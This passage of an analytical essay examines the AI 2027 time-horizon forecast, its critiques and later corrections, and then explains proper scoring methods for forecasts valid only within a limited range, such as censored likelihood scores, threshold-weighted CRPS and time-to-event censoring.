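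The full model adds a research speed-up, on the assumption that better AI tools help companies develop the next AI systems. The speed-up multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's median estimate, by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The model assumes that AI tools don't affect computing power, so it averages this multiplier with a factor of 1 for computing power. The formula therefore measures time in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and each successive month takes less calendar time. With this speed-up, even the "exponential" case accelerates. The model also adds a median of 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and allows for companies having better systems internally than they have released.

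### The range that the model declared

Lifland and Jurkovic stated a range for the superexponential trend, from the present to the horizon required for a superhuman coder. Beyond that, they used a separate "takeoff" forecast, because AI systems would by then be doing much of the research. They therefore gave a boundary, a reason for it and a method for forecasting beyond it, which is more than the 1960 population paper offered.

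The problem is that the boundary's location was uncertain. Lifland's median threshold was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. He thought 6 months might be enough on real work, but METR's tasks are easier than real work, so he set the figure on METR's scale much higher. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Each run of the simulation drew an exact threshold, but an observer could not know which one applied. If growth had stopped following the curve at 500 hours, the miss would have been inside the range according to Lifland's median but outside it according to Jurkovic's.

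The threshold had not become clearer by August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, listed it among the "huge weaknesses" of extrapolating time horizons. They said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

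The vague boundary had only a modest effect on the forecast date in the superexponential case. At 2,000 working hours a year, the two median thresholds are 250 and 20,000 hours. The bare superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, while a constant doubling time would take 45 and 73. The 80-fold difference between the thresholds moves the date by less than eight months on the superexponential curve, because that curve reaches every finite threshold before month 45.

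titotal made the same point by going to extremes. For 2030 the formula returns a complex number, because it raises a negative number to a fractional power. And since the infinity date T₀/α contains neither the starting horizon nor the threshold, someone could start at a nanosecond, require a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried something similar on the full simulation, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

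titotal conceded that a formula which eventually breaks is not necessarily wrong, and that one could defend this one as an approximation over a short period. It's a fair concession, but it covers less than the forecast needed. Near the start the curve is a good approximation to many things, including a plain exponential. Jurkovic's threshold lies 65% of the way to infinity and Lifland's 82%. By the time the curve reaches Lifland's threshold, a doubling takes less than four weeks. The forecast used the part of the curve where the assumed acceleration matters most, and where there were no data.

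### Starting from a lower level

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the nanosecond test changes the wrong thing. If doublings get easier because AI systems become more capable, the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the calendar date. A system with a shorter horizon should therefore start with a longer doubling time, so the whole curve should move to the right.

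If the starting horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling would take 5 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 50 months instead of 45. If it were 15 nanoseconds, about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, the first doubling would take 16 years and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years, so the absurd result disappears.

This answers the nanosecond test, but it also commits the forecasters to a claim about the past. If doubling time depends on the horizon, each doubling must have taken about 11% longer than the one after it. On the bare curve, the doubling that took seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, would have begun around February 2023 at a horizon of about 50 seconds. Anyone can compare such figures with the record by backcasting, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past.

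titotal had already tried one on the full model, and it went badly. The superexponential version missed METR's historical data, and the research multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022. The multiplier compares research with AI tools to research without them, so this would mean that the tools of 2022 had slowed research by 40%.

The cause was partly a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1 in the past. Fixing this made the median arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months later. Together with fixes for the other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few smaller changes, it moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability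 of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

That 27-month shift came mostly from rechecking the model, with little new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's replacement, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it used smaller estimates of research speed-ups before that point. Correcting a forecast is good practice, but anyone who scores one has to state which version they used. The original can still be scored because Lifland and Jurkovic dated their later edits and kept the April figures in the results table.

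After the fix, the superexponential backcast fitted METR's data much better, and the exponential one fitted the three earliest points worse. AI Futures Project attributed the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. It also gave backcasts limited weight in general. METR's historical trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties. If the past data are too thin for a bad fit to count against the curve, a good fit can't count for it either. The group accepts this and relies mainly on conceptual arguments.

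### Arguments for a horizon that becomes infinite

METR's original time-horizon paper contains the best-known argument that an exponential trend cannot hold all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). If an AGI can complete every task that human experts can, at any length, with at least 80% success, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must go from finite to infinite in a finite time, and no exponential does that.

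In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument but doubted that it applied, because success rates might keep falling as tasks got longer. titotal pointed out that it was the only one of their arguments that required an infinite curve. By December the AI Futures Project had accepted it. The group emphasised that the horizon is relative to humans, so an AI system only needs to match people on long tasks, however hard those tasks are. Longer tasks also give the AI system more time and computing power, which might help it succeed.

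In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton objects to an infinite horizon because practical systems always have some chance of error. If a longer task were a row of million-year tasks with independent failures, a system that completes each one 99% of the time would complete ten in a row 90% of the time and 22 in a row 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon would therefore be finite, at about 22 million years. Lifland, replying to Hilton, called this the main argument against an infinite horizon, though he suspected that the result depends on how the definition treats speed and cost.

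The second argument is that a person who can manage a one-year project has already learned to plan, divide up work and recover from mistakes, and may need few new skills for a two-year project. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should then take less progress than going from 1 minute to 2, where much of the difficulty lies in specialised knowledge. titotal doubted that this would apply to language models, since they have far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones to learn from.

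Both arguments are about long tasks, so even if they are right, they don't show that acceleration had begun at 15 minutes or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland later tried to check the 10% against his own experience of coding. His estimates implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon would become infinite after 64 months with a 7% reduction, 45 months with the published 10%, and 15 months with 30%.

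METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reaches a similar view. It accepts that there is a good argument for the horizon eventually becoming infinite, but warns that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to a parameter on which there is little data. titotal had complained that the April model gave this parameter no uncertainty, and Lifland's May update changed that.

Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin between weeks and months. This suggests that the curve needed a lower boundary as well as an upper one, with ordinary exponential growth below it. One version of the model included a delayed start, but Lifland thought it seemed ad hoc and considered removing it. A delayed start would have improved scoring, because everyone would have known from the stated starting point that early data could not test the acceleration.

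Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sets the boundary by type of task instead. It argues that on software tasks with easily checked results, AI systems are already well into the superexponential regime because they can keep noticing and repairing their mistakes. This claim could be tested if someone chose the list of qualifying tasks before measuring.

### How much weight the data could bear

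When the forecast came out, the empirical case for acceleration was that METR's doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months over 2019 to 2025. Hilton argues that nobody should put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to such measurements. He thinks the trend may well become superexponential one day, when AI speeds up AI research, but he claims that the existing data provide almost no evidence about when this will happen.

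He has a simpler explanation for the fast recent trend. The newest systems were reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning, which had started with a small computing budget. Companies could increase that budget very quickly until it was comparable to what they spent on older methods, so the result would be a temporary bump. Other techniques might produce further bumps, but we can't tell from the steepness of this one how often they will come, and the five-year trend may already include some.

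Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. A task twice as long gives an AI system feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon. He also questions the argument that general skills will make long projects easy, because the same reasoning would predict faster and faster gains in chess programs' ratings as they master tactics, and that hasn't happened. Lifland answers that top chess programs may be close to the limit of the game, while an AI system with a horizon of a million years would only just match a top human.

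Lifland and titotal mostly agree about the data. Lifland wrote that the measurements did little to separate the hypotheses, and that he gave weight to superexponential growth because of the conceptual arguments. titotal found two accelerating curves that fitted the data equally well and then diverged completely. A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reaches the conclusion in its title with a more careful statistical model.

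Hilton's alternative is a forecast that others can score. A one-year forecast fits an exponential to the last year of data, and a five-year forecast fits one to the last five years. The rule gives a finite value for every date and predicts slower growth over longer periods if the older trend was slower. He expected it to beat a superexponential fit.

In autumn 2026, Hilton described evidence that might change his mind. Noam Brown of OpenAI had observed that the mathematics problems AI could solve were taking human mathematicians about ten times longer each year, from 5 seconds for school exercises to around 100 minutes for olympiad problems. On that trend, AI in 2026 should have been solving problems that take people about 15 hours, far short of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. Brown said AI reached that level much sooner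 than he expected. Hilton wrote that a careful measurement confirming a break in the trend would be substantial evidence against his argument. He has not yet accepted that the trend broke, partly because people hear about the open problems AI solves but seldom about its failures.

### How the forecast has fared

Early attempts to compare the forecast with new results used the wrong curve. The graph published with AI 2027 was supposed to show each doubling as 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. A coding error then applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. When new OpenAI systems fell close to this curve, Scott Alexander, who wrote up the scenario, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo presented them as support for the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. AI Futures Project later apologised for the error. It said that the drawn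 curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so a correct graph would have made the new systems look even further ahead. It also said that the results were mostly evidence about the speed of doubling, and hardly any evidence about whether doubling was accelerating.

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had together moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July the group changed this to "more like 75%". The scenario predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after April 2025. That would take about 35 months if the 65% pace continued, putting the coder in early 2028, or about 31 months at the 75% pace, putting it in late 2027.

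The grade is for the scenario, which was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, so progress could be slower than the scenario without being slower than either forecast. An arrival in 2028 would also be consistent with the time-horizon method, whose 80% intervals ran from 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and from 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. Such wide intervals honestly reflect the forecasters' uncertainty, but they make the arrival date only a weak test of the method.

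One item in the grade shows how a change in the starting point can affect a score. AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because METR's study finding that AI tools slowed developers down had not yet appeared. By late 2025, its estimate had reached only about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. This was real progress from the lower starting point, but almost none from the published one.

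The 80% horizon gives a more direct test of the curve. For November 2025, month 8, the accelerating curve gives 54 minutes and the constant doubling time gives 51. METR's estimates for that month's leading releases, on the task suite then in use, were 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. The higher estimate is equivalent to about one doubling in eight months. Both curves were too high by a factor of about 1.6, so the error is evidence against the initial doubling time of 4.5 months but very little evidence about the acceleration.

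The forecast was too fast on the 80% horizon but would have been too slow on the 50% horizon, METR's headline measure. In January 2026 METR wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper, while the accelerating curve implies only a 4.3-fold increase over nine months. Lifland and Jurkovic named the 80% horizon in advance, so that is the measure to use, even though the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long according to the reanalysis of METR's data.

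Changes in the measurement complicate later comparisons. METR adopted a revised suite in January 2026, and its first estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was a little over an hour. The accelerating curve gives 95 minutes for that month and the constant one gives 82. The correction to the 50% horizons followed in March, and METR added the much longer tasks in November. For November, month 20, the accelerating curve gives about 12 hours and the constant one gives 5.4. That gap is wide enough to test the acceleration, but only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point, is scored on the same tasks as the newest systems.

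The forecasters have shortened their timelines again, this time because of a different measure. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now expect a system that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. METR's estimate supports the research speed-up, the other accelerating part of the 2025 model. It doesn't test the claim that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10%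 less progress than the last, because the speed-up would make each doubling take less calendar time even if that claim were false.

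## Scoring a forecast inside its range

Scoring only the forecasts whose outcomes fall inside the claimed range rewards exaggeration and can easily rank a bad forecaster above a perfect one. Suppose a modeller claims that her curve for the time horizon holds between 32 and 128 hours, and on the scoring date the horizon turns out to be 300 hours. A scorer following this rule would ignore her forecast, which seems fair because her claim didn't cover 300 hours.

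### Why dropping cases rewards exaggeration

Say the true probability that the horizon lands in the range is 20%. One forecaster says 20% and another says 90%. If the scorer counts only the cases that land in the range, the forecaster who said 90% wins every comparison, and she would do better still by saying 100%. Counting every case reverses the result. These are the logarithmic scores, where lower is better:

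| Stated probability | Score if inside (20% of cases) | Score if outside (80% of cases) | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.86 |

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, thinking of how the public judges forecasts of disasters. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, newspapers praised the economists who had predicted it. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy, and a forecaster has to choose between stating her beliefs and looking competent.

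Point forecasts have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and some larger noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run average. The "extremist" knew the predictable part but deliberately added 2.5 standard deviations to it. The table gives their average absolute errors:

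| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's overall error is about four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist scores better on the top 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes are usually that high partly because of random noise that nobody could have forecast, so the perfect forecast looks too low for them.

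The algebra shows how far a forecaster should exaggerate. Suppose the scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If the forecaster's true beliefs have density g, she gets the best expected score by reporting

f(y) = w(y)·g(y) / ∫ w(z)·g(z) dz

Dropping cases is the same as setting w to 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Under the formula, the forecaster's best report then puts all her probability inside the range, whatever she believes.

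This can change the ranking of real models too. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could drift over time was the most accurate for both. When they counted only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a plain model with fixed parameters scored best. When they counted only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

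The effect is small when the outcome is highly predictable. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme outcomes once the noise was small enough. So the problem should be worse when forecasting the time horizon two years ahead than one month ahead.

### Selecting by what the forecaster knew

A scorer can still choose a subset of forecasts, as long as the scorer chooses it using only information the forecaster had at the time. The forecaster still does best to report what she believes, because she can't learn anything new about the outcome from the selection.

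Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the difference with supermarket sales. A shop forecasts average daily sales for thousands of items. Among the items that sell nothing on a given day, every forecast will have been too high, because only an item that never sells has an average of zero. This happens even if the forecasts are as good as possible. Tichy recommends grouping items by their forecasts instead. Items with a forecast of five sales should sell five on average, and if they don't, the forecasts are biased.

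Scoring a growth model only while capability is below the top of the model's range is a mistake because it gives slow growth too much weight. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and is equally likely to double every four months or every eight. A scorer checks it every four months and counts the result only if it is below 128 hours. If growth is fast, the scorer counts two results, at 32 and 64 hours, before the horizon reaches 128. If growth is slow, the scorer counts five. On average, five of every seven scores come from slow growth, although fast growth was just as likely.

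The effect on a single forecast is worse. Sixteen months after the start, the horizon is 256 hours if growth is fast and 64 hours if it is slow, and only the slow case is scored. In that case, a forecaster who honestly gave each a 50% chance gets a logarithmic score of 0.69, while one who was certain of slow growth gets a perfect 0. If growth is fast, the second forecaster is wrong but receives no score.

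The scorer can fix this by checking the horizon when the forecast is made. She could ask for a new four-month forecast whenever the latest measured horizon is below 128 hours, and score every one, even if the horizon has passed 128 hours by the time the forecast falls due. Histories with slow growth would still contribute more forecasts and so carry more weight in the average, but no forecaster could improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. The scorer must still decide how to score a model on an outcome beyond its range.

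### Keeping every case but recording less

In censoring, a standard statistical technique, statisticians record only that a value fell in some region, not what the value was. For the model that claims to hold between 32 and 128 hours, they would record a horizon of 300 hours only as "outside the range". The modeller would have to say how likely the horizon was to leave the range, but not how likely it was to be 300 hours.

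de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that this works very generally. Take any strictly proper score, censor both the forecast and the outcome in the same way, and apply the score to what is left. A forecaster gets the best expected result only if her probabilities are right everywhere inside the range. How she divides the rest of the probability outside it doesn't matter.

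Their example is a vase with one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue. His friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Scored on all three colours, Pam's expected logarithmic score is 0.20 better than Jim's, because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim cares only about winning. If the scorer records only "silver" or "not silver", Jim's probability of one in six is exactly right, and Pam's expected score is 0.07 worse than his.

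Applied to the logarithmic score, censoring gives the *censored likelihood score*, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) proposed in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*. Let f be the forecaster's probability density and P the total probability she gives to the range. Then

score = −ln f(y) if the outcome y is inside the range
score = −ln(1 − P) if it is outside

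A more general version uses a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the range can fade out gradually:

score = −w(y)·ln f(y) − (1 − w(y))·ln(1 − ∫ w(z)·f(z) dz)

The censored score does not depend on where an outcome outside the range fell, so a forecast gets the same score whether the outcome is 129 hours or 10,000 hours. Like the ordinary logarithmic score, it also gives no credit for near misses inside the range, since it uses only the density at the outcome.

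Diks and colleagues also proposed a *conditional likelihood score*, which replaces f(y) with f(y)/P inside the range and gives zero outside it. This removes the reward for exaggeration but also discards P. Two forecasters who agree on the shape of the distribution inside the range would tie, even if one gave the range a 5% chance and the other 95%. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that adding a proper score for whether the outcome lands in the range solves this. With logarithmic scores, the sum for an outcome inside the range is −ln(f(y)/P) − ln P = −ln f(y), so the combined score is the same as the censored score.

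### A score that counts near misses

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) gives credit for being close. For every possible threshold z, it asks whether the outcome is at or below z, takes the Brier score of the forecaster's answer, and adds these up. If F(z) is her probability that the outcome is at most z, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For a forecaster who names one number with certainty, the CRPS is just the absolute error.

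The *threshold-weighted CRPS* puts a weight inside the integral:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z)·(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

*Weighted scoringRules* (2023) credits the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and to Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011. The weight w depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y, so every case counts and the score stays proper. If w is 1 from 32 to 128 hours and 0 elsewhere, the forecast's accuracy at thresholds outside that range doesn't affect the score.

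When the range has only one end, the score is easy to calculate. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation of Generative Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) evaluates rain forecasts made from radar images, in which most of the variation is among values too low to mean rain. The paper raises every value below the rain threshold to the threshold, in both the forecasts and the observations, and then computes the ordinary CRPS. Dry cases stay in the test, but differences between dry values no longer affect the score.

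*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) points out that when a range has two ends, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how much probability the forecaster puts below the range and how much above it. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a 60% chance to the horizon landing between 32 and 128 hours, spread evenly over the two doublings. Ann puts her other 40% above the range, and Bob puts his below it. If the horizon turns out to be 20 hours, their censored likelihood scores are the same, −ln 0.4 = 0.92, but on the threshold-weighted CRPS, measured in doublings, Ann gets 1.04 and Bob gets 0.24.

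de Punder and colleagues want a score that depends only on the forecast inside the range, so they offer a censored version of the CRPS that removes this difference. They also accept that the extra information can be useful in some applications, and growth forecasting seems to be one. Ann expected the horizon to pass through the range and Bob expected it to fall short. Anyone deciding how soon to prepare for more capable systems would want the score to separate them.

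### When the range contains few outcomes

Weighted scores can mislead when hardly any outcomes reach the range. Lerch and colleagues considered the extreme case in which none do. The scores then depend only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the range, and whoever gave it least wins. If one forecaster had said 1% and another 20%, their censored likelihood scores would be 0.01 and 0.22, where lower is better. That is reasonable for a single question, but a run of such results could make the first forecaster seem to understand growth inside the range, even though no outcomes fell there.

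Lerch and colleagues also doubted that weighting helps identify the better forecast. In their simulations, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score often did at least as well as tests using weighted scores. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If two forecasts specify the whole distribution and one of them is true, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods on all the data, so discarding some of the detail can only weaken the test.

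de Punder and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for forecasts that specify only what happens inside a range. In that case, the most powerful test compares the censored likelihoods. A growth model with a limited range is a forecast of this kind, so the censored score is the natural choice for it. If both models claim to hold everywhere, the ordinary score is usually better. Neither theorem applies if both models are somewhat wrong, which is the usual situation, so a careful scorer would report both scores.

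### Forecasting when each level is reached

Asking for dates instead of levels also avoids selecting slow histories. The scorer lists some levels in the range, such as 32, 64 and 128 hours, and each forecaster gives a probability distribution for the date the horizon first reaches each one. Every history then produces a result for every level, which is an early date if growth is fast and a late date or none if growth is slow. The levels must be exact numbers, unlike the AI 2027 threshold.

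The scorer also fixes a closing date, τ. Leaving out any levels not reached by then would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrate this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* by simulating the failure times of 10,000 products, which five imaginary forecasters predict. Hannah has the best information and uses it correctly, while Penny has the same information but predicts failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. When only those are scored, Penny beats Hannah, with an average CRPS of 0.24 against 0.32, because scoring only early failures favours forecasts that are too early.

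The remedy is to treat the remaining cases as censored at τ. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time t, and f is its density, the censored logarithmic score is

score = −ln f(t) if the event happens at time t, before τ
score = −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it hasn't happened by τ

This is the censored likelihood score again, with time as the outcome. The corresponding CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all dates up to τ. With a closing date of six months, Hannah scores 0.23 and Penny 0.28. Lower is better, so the CRPS correctly ranks Hannah ahead of Penny.

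A scorer must not record an unreached level as if it had been reached at τ. As *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) explains, a censoring time represents every later outcome that remains possible, not an event on that day. Scoring the forecast by its density at τ would reward a forecaster for expecting the level to be reached on the closing date.

Here is a small example. The horizon is 16 hours at the start and the closing date is one year later. Two forecasters give these probabilities:

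| Level | Forecaster | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | Fast | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 32 hours | Slow | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 64 hours | Fast | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 64 hours | Slow | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 128 hours | Fast | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 128 hours | Slow | 2% | 18% | 80% |

The horizon reaches 32 hours in month 5 and 64 hours in month 11, but hasn't reached 128 hours when the year ends. On the two levels reached, Fast's total logarithmic score is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.45 = 1.02, which is lower, and so better, than Slow's −ln 0.60 − ln 0.50 = 1.20. The unreached level adds −ln 0.20 = 1.61 to Fast's total and −ln 0.80 = 0.22 to Slow's, which brings the totals to 2.63 and 1.43 and puts Slow well ahead.

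One slow year delays all three levels, so adding the scores counts the same surprise more than once. The scorer could instead ask for a forecast of the wait between one level and the next, so that the forecast for 64 hours depends on when the horizon reached 32 hours. Under the logarithmic score, the scores for the waits add up to a score for the whole path.

Scoring with a closing date works for median dates but not for mean dates. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything up to τ and leave a 20% chance that the level is reached later. If it is, one expects it two years after τ and the other expects it 50 years after. Their mean dates differ by almost ten years, and nothing that happens before τ can show which is better. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score can fix this for means, but that medians, other percentiles and ranges between percentiles don't have the problem. Their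 method also allows for events that may never happen. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours never reaches 128 hours, and the scorer can treat that as later than τ.

When neither forecaster is ideal, the choice of closing date τ can decide who wins. In the simulation, Omar has the same information as Hannah but predicts failures too late, while Muli has less information but uses it correctly. With a closing date of six months, Omar wins with a score of 0.38 to Muli's 0.44. With a closing date of twelve months, Muli wins with 0.92 to Omar's 0.94. The scorer therefore has to announce the closing date before anyone forecasts.

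Weather forecasters already use the method. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that predict when Australian rivers will first pass a flood level within the next seven days. For more than 81% of the 665 forecast times, the river did not pass even the minor level in that period. Scoring only the forecasts that were followed by a flood would have discarded most of the evidence, including all the false alarms. With censoring, one system's average score was 3.3 hours and the other's was 3.7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

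Taggart and colleagues assume a fixed closing date, but AI horizons, unlike rivers, can also become impossible to measure reliably when systems grow too capable for the tests. METR, for example, called results above 16 hours unreliable. Cancelling a question whenever the test suite saturates would drop the histories in which horizons grew quickly, which is the opposite of the earlier bias. A better rule would record that the horizon crossed the level between the last reliable measurement below it and the first reliable one above it, and score each forecaster on the probability they gave to that interval.

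### Comparing models on the questions they share

Models with different ranges give forecasts for different questions. A model's *coverage* is the share of the questions for which it gives a forecast. Models with low coverage often look better than they are because they give no forecasts for the hard questions.

Suppose a growth model gives forecasts for the six of ten questions that fall within its range, with an average loss of 0.30. The simple extrapolation gives forecasts for all ten, with an average loss of 0.25 on the same six and 1.00 on the other four. Its overall average is 0.55, so the growth model appears much better, even though it is worse on the six questions they share.

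Comparing two models on their shared questions solves this problem, but it lets whoever built the narrower model choose the test. A modeller who knows that the baseline is weak just after a sudden jump in capability could claim a range that covers only those periods. The result would show that her model is better in those periods, but not that it is better at forecasting growth overall.

When there are many models, they may also have few questions in common. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) used pairwise comparisons to evaluate forecasts of deaths.

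A pairwise comparison starts with the ratio of two models' average scores on the questions they share:

θ(A, B) = average score of A ÷ average score of B

The scorer computes θ(A), the geometric mean of A's ratios against every model, including A itself. A's relative skill is θ(A) divided by the baseline's θ. A value below 1 means A did better than the baseline. If every model answers every question, relative skill equals A's average score divided by the baseline's. The scores have to be positive, which rules out the logarithmic score for densities, because it can be negative.

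The method lets models with partly different questions appear in one ranking, but the result depends on who else takes part. Suppose A scores 0.2 on five questions and 0.8 on another five, while the baseline scores 0.8 on the first five and 0.2 on the others. Their averages are equal, so A's relative skill is 1. Now a third model, C, enters, answers only the first five questions and scores 0.4 on each. A's ratio against C is 0.5 and the baseline's is 2. The new figures are

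θ(A) = (1 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.79
θ(baseline) = (1 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.26

A's relative skill falls to 0.63, which makes it look 37% better than the baseline, although neither A nor the baseline changed a forecast. A modeller could enter such a helper on purpose. Requiring every model to answer a minimum share of the questions makes this tactic harder, and publishing A's direct comparison with the baseline would expose it.

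Dividing by the baseline's score can also reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. On a single question, it multiplies her score by a weight that depends on the outcome, which makes a proper score improper. Suppose the baseline gives an 80% chance of yes on a yes-or-no question, and the forecaster agrees. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, so she gets the lowest expected ratio by reporting 98%. The incentive fades over many independent questions, because the baseline's average score becomes nearly fixed, but growth forecasts rarely have many independent questions. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids the problem, because her report can't change the baseline's score.

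### Completing a model with the baseline

A scorer can also fill the gaps. Wherever the growth model makes no forecast, she uses the baseline's forecast instead, so that the completed model answers everything. Its advantage over the baseline is zero on the filled questions, and its average advantage over all questions is therefore

overall advantage = coverage × average advantage inside the range

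A model that covers 10% of the questions and improves the score by 0.20 on each has an overall advantage of 0.02. A model that covers 80% and improves the score by only 0.05 on each has an overall advantage of 0.04, so it improves the forecasts more, even though its advantage inside its range is smaller. Scoring models by overall advantage also gives modellers a sensible incentive to cover every question on which they expect to beat the baseline, and no others.

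Completion still favours caution if the scorer ranks models by their total scores without showing their coverage. A model that copies the baseline on almost every question will finish close to it, ahead of every model that departed from the baseline more often and scored worse than it. Completion is also easy to exploit if modellers can choose the range late. For example, a model with no skill might beat the baseline by 0.10 on half the questions and lose by 0.10 on the rest. If the modeller can replace the losing forecasts with the baseline's after seeing the answers, the model gets an overall advantage of 0.05. The scorer also has to use the same baseline for every model, or their totals won't be comparable.

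When the range is a set of outcomes rather than a set of questions, the scorer has to join two distributions. The growth model supplies the density inside the range and the total probability outside it, and the baseline decides how to spread that outside probability. Write P for the growth model's probability of landing in the range and P₀ and f₀ for the baseline's probability and density. Outside the range, the completed density is

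f(y) = (1 − P)·f₀(y)/(1 − P₀)

When the outcome falls outside the range, the completed model's advantage over the baseline on the ordinary logarithmic score is ln(1 − P) − ln(1 − P₀). This equals the difference between their censored likelihood scores, and the equality also holds when the outcome falls inside the range. Completing a model in this way therefore gives the same comparison as censoring it, so a scorer who finds censoring hard to explain can describe it as borrowing the baseline's forecast outside the range.

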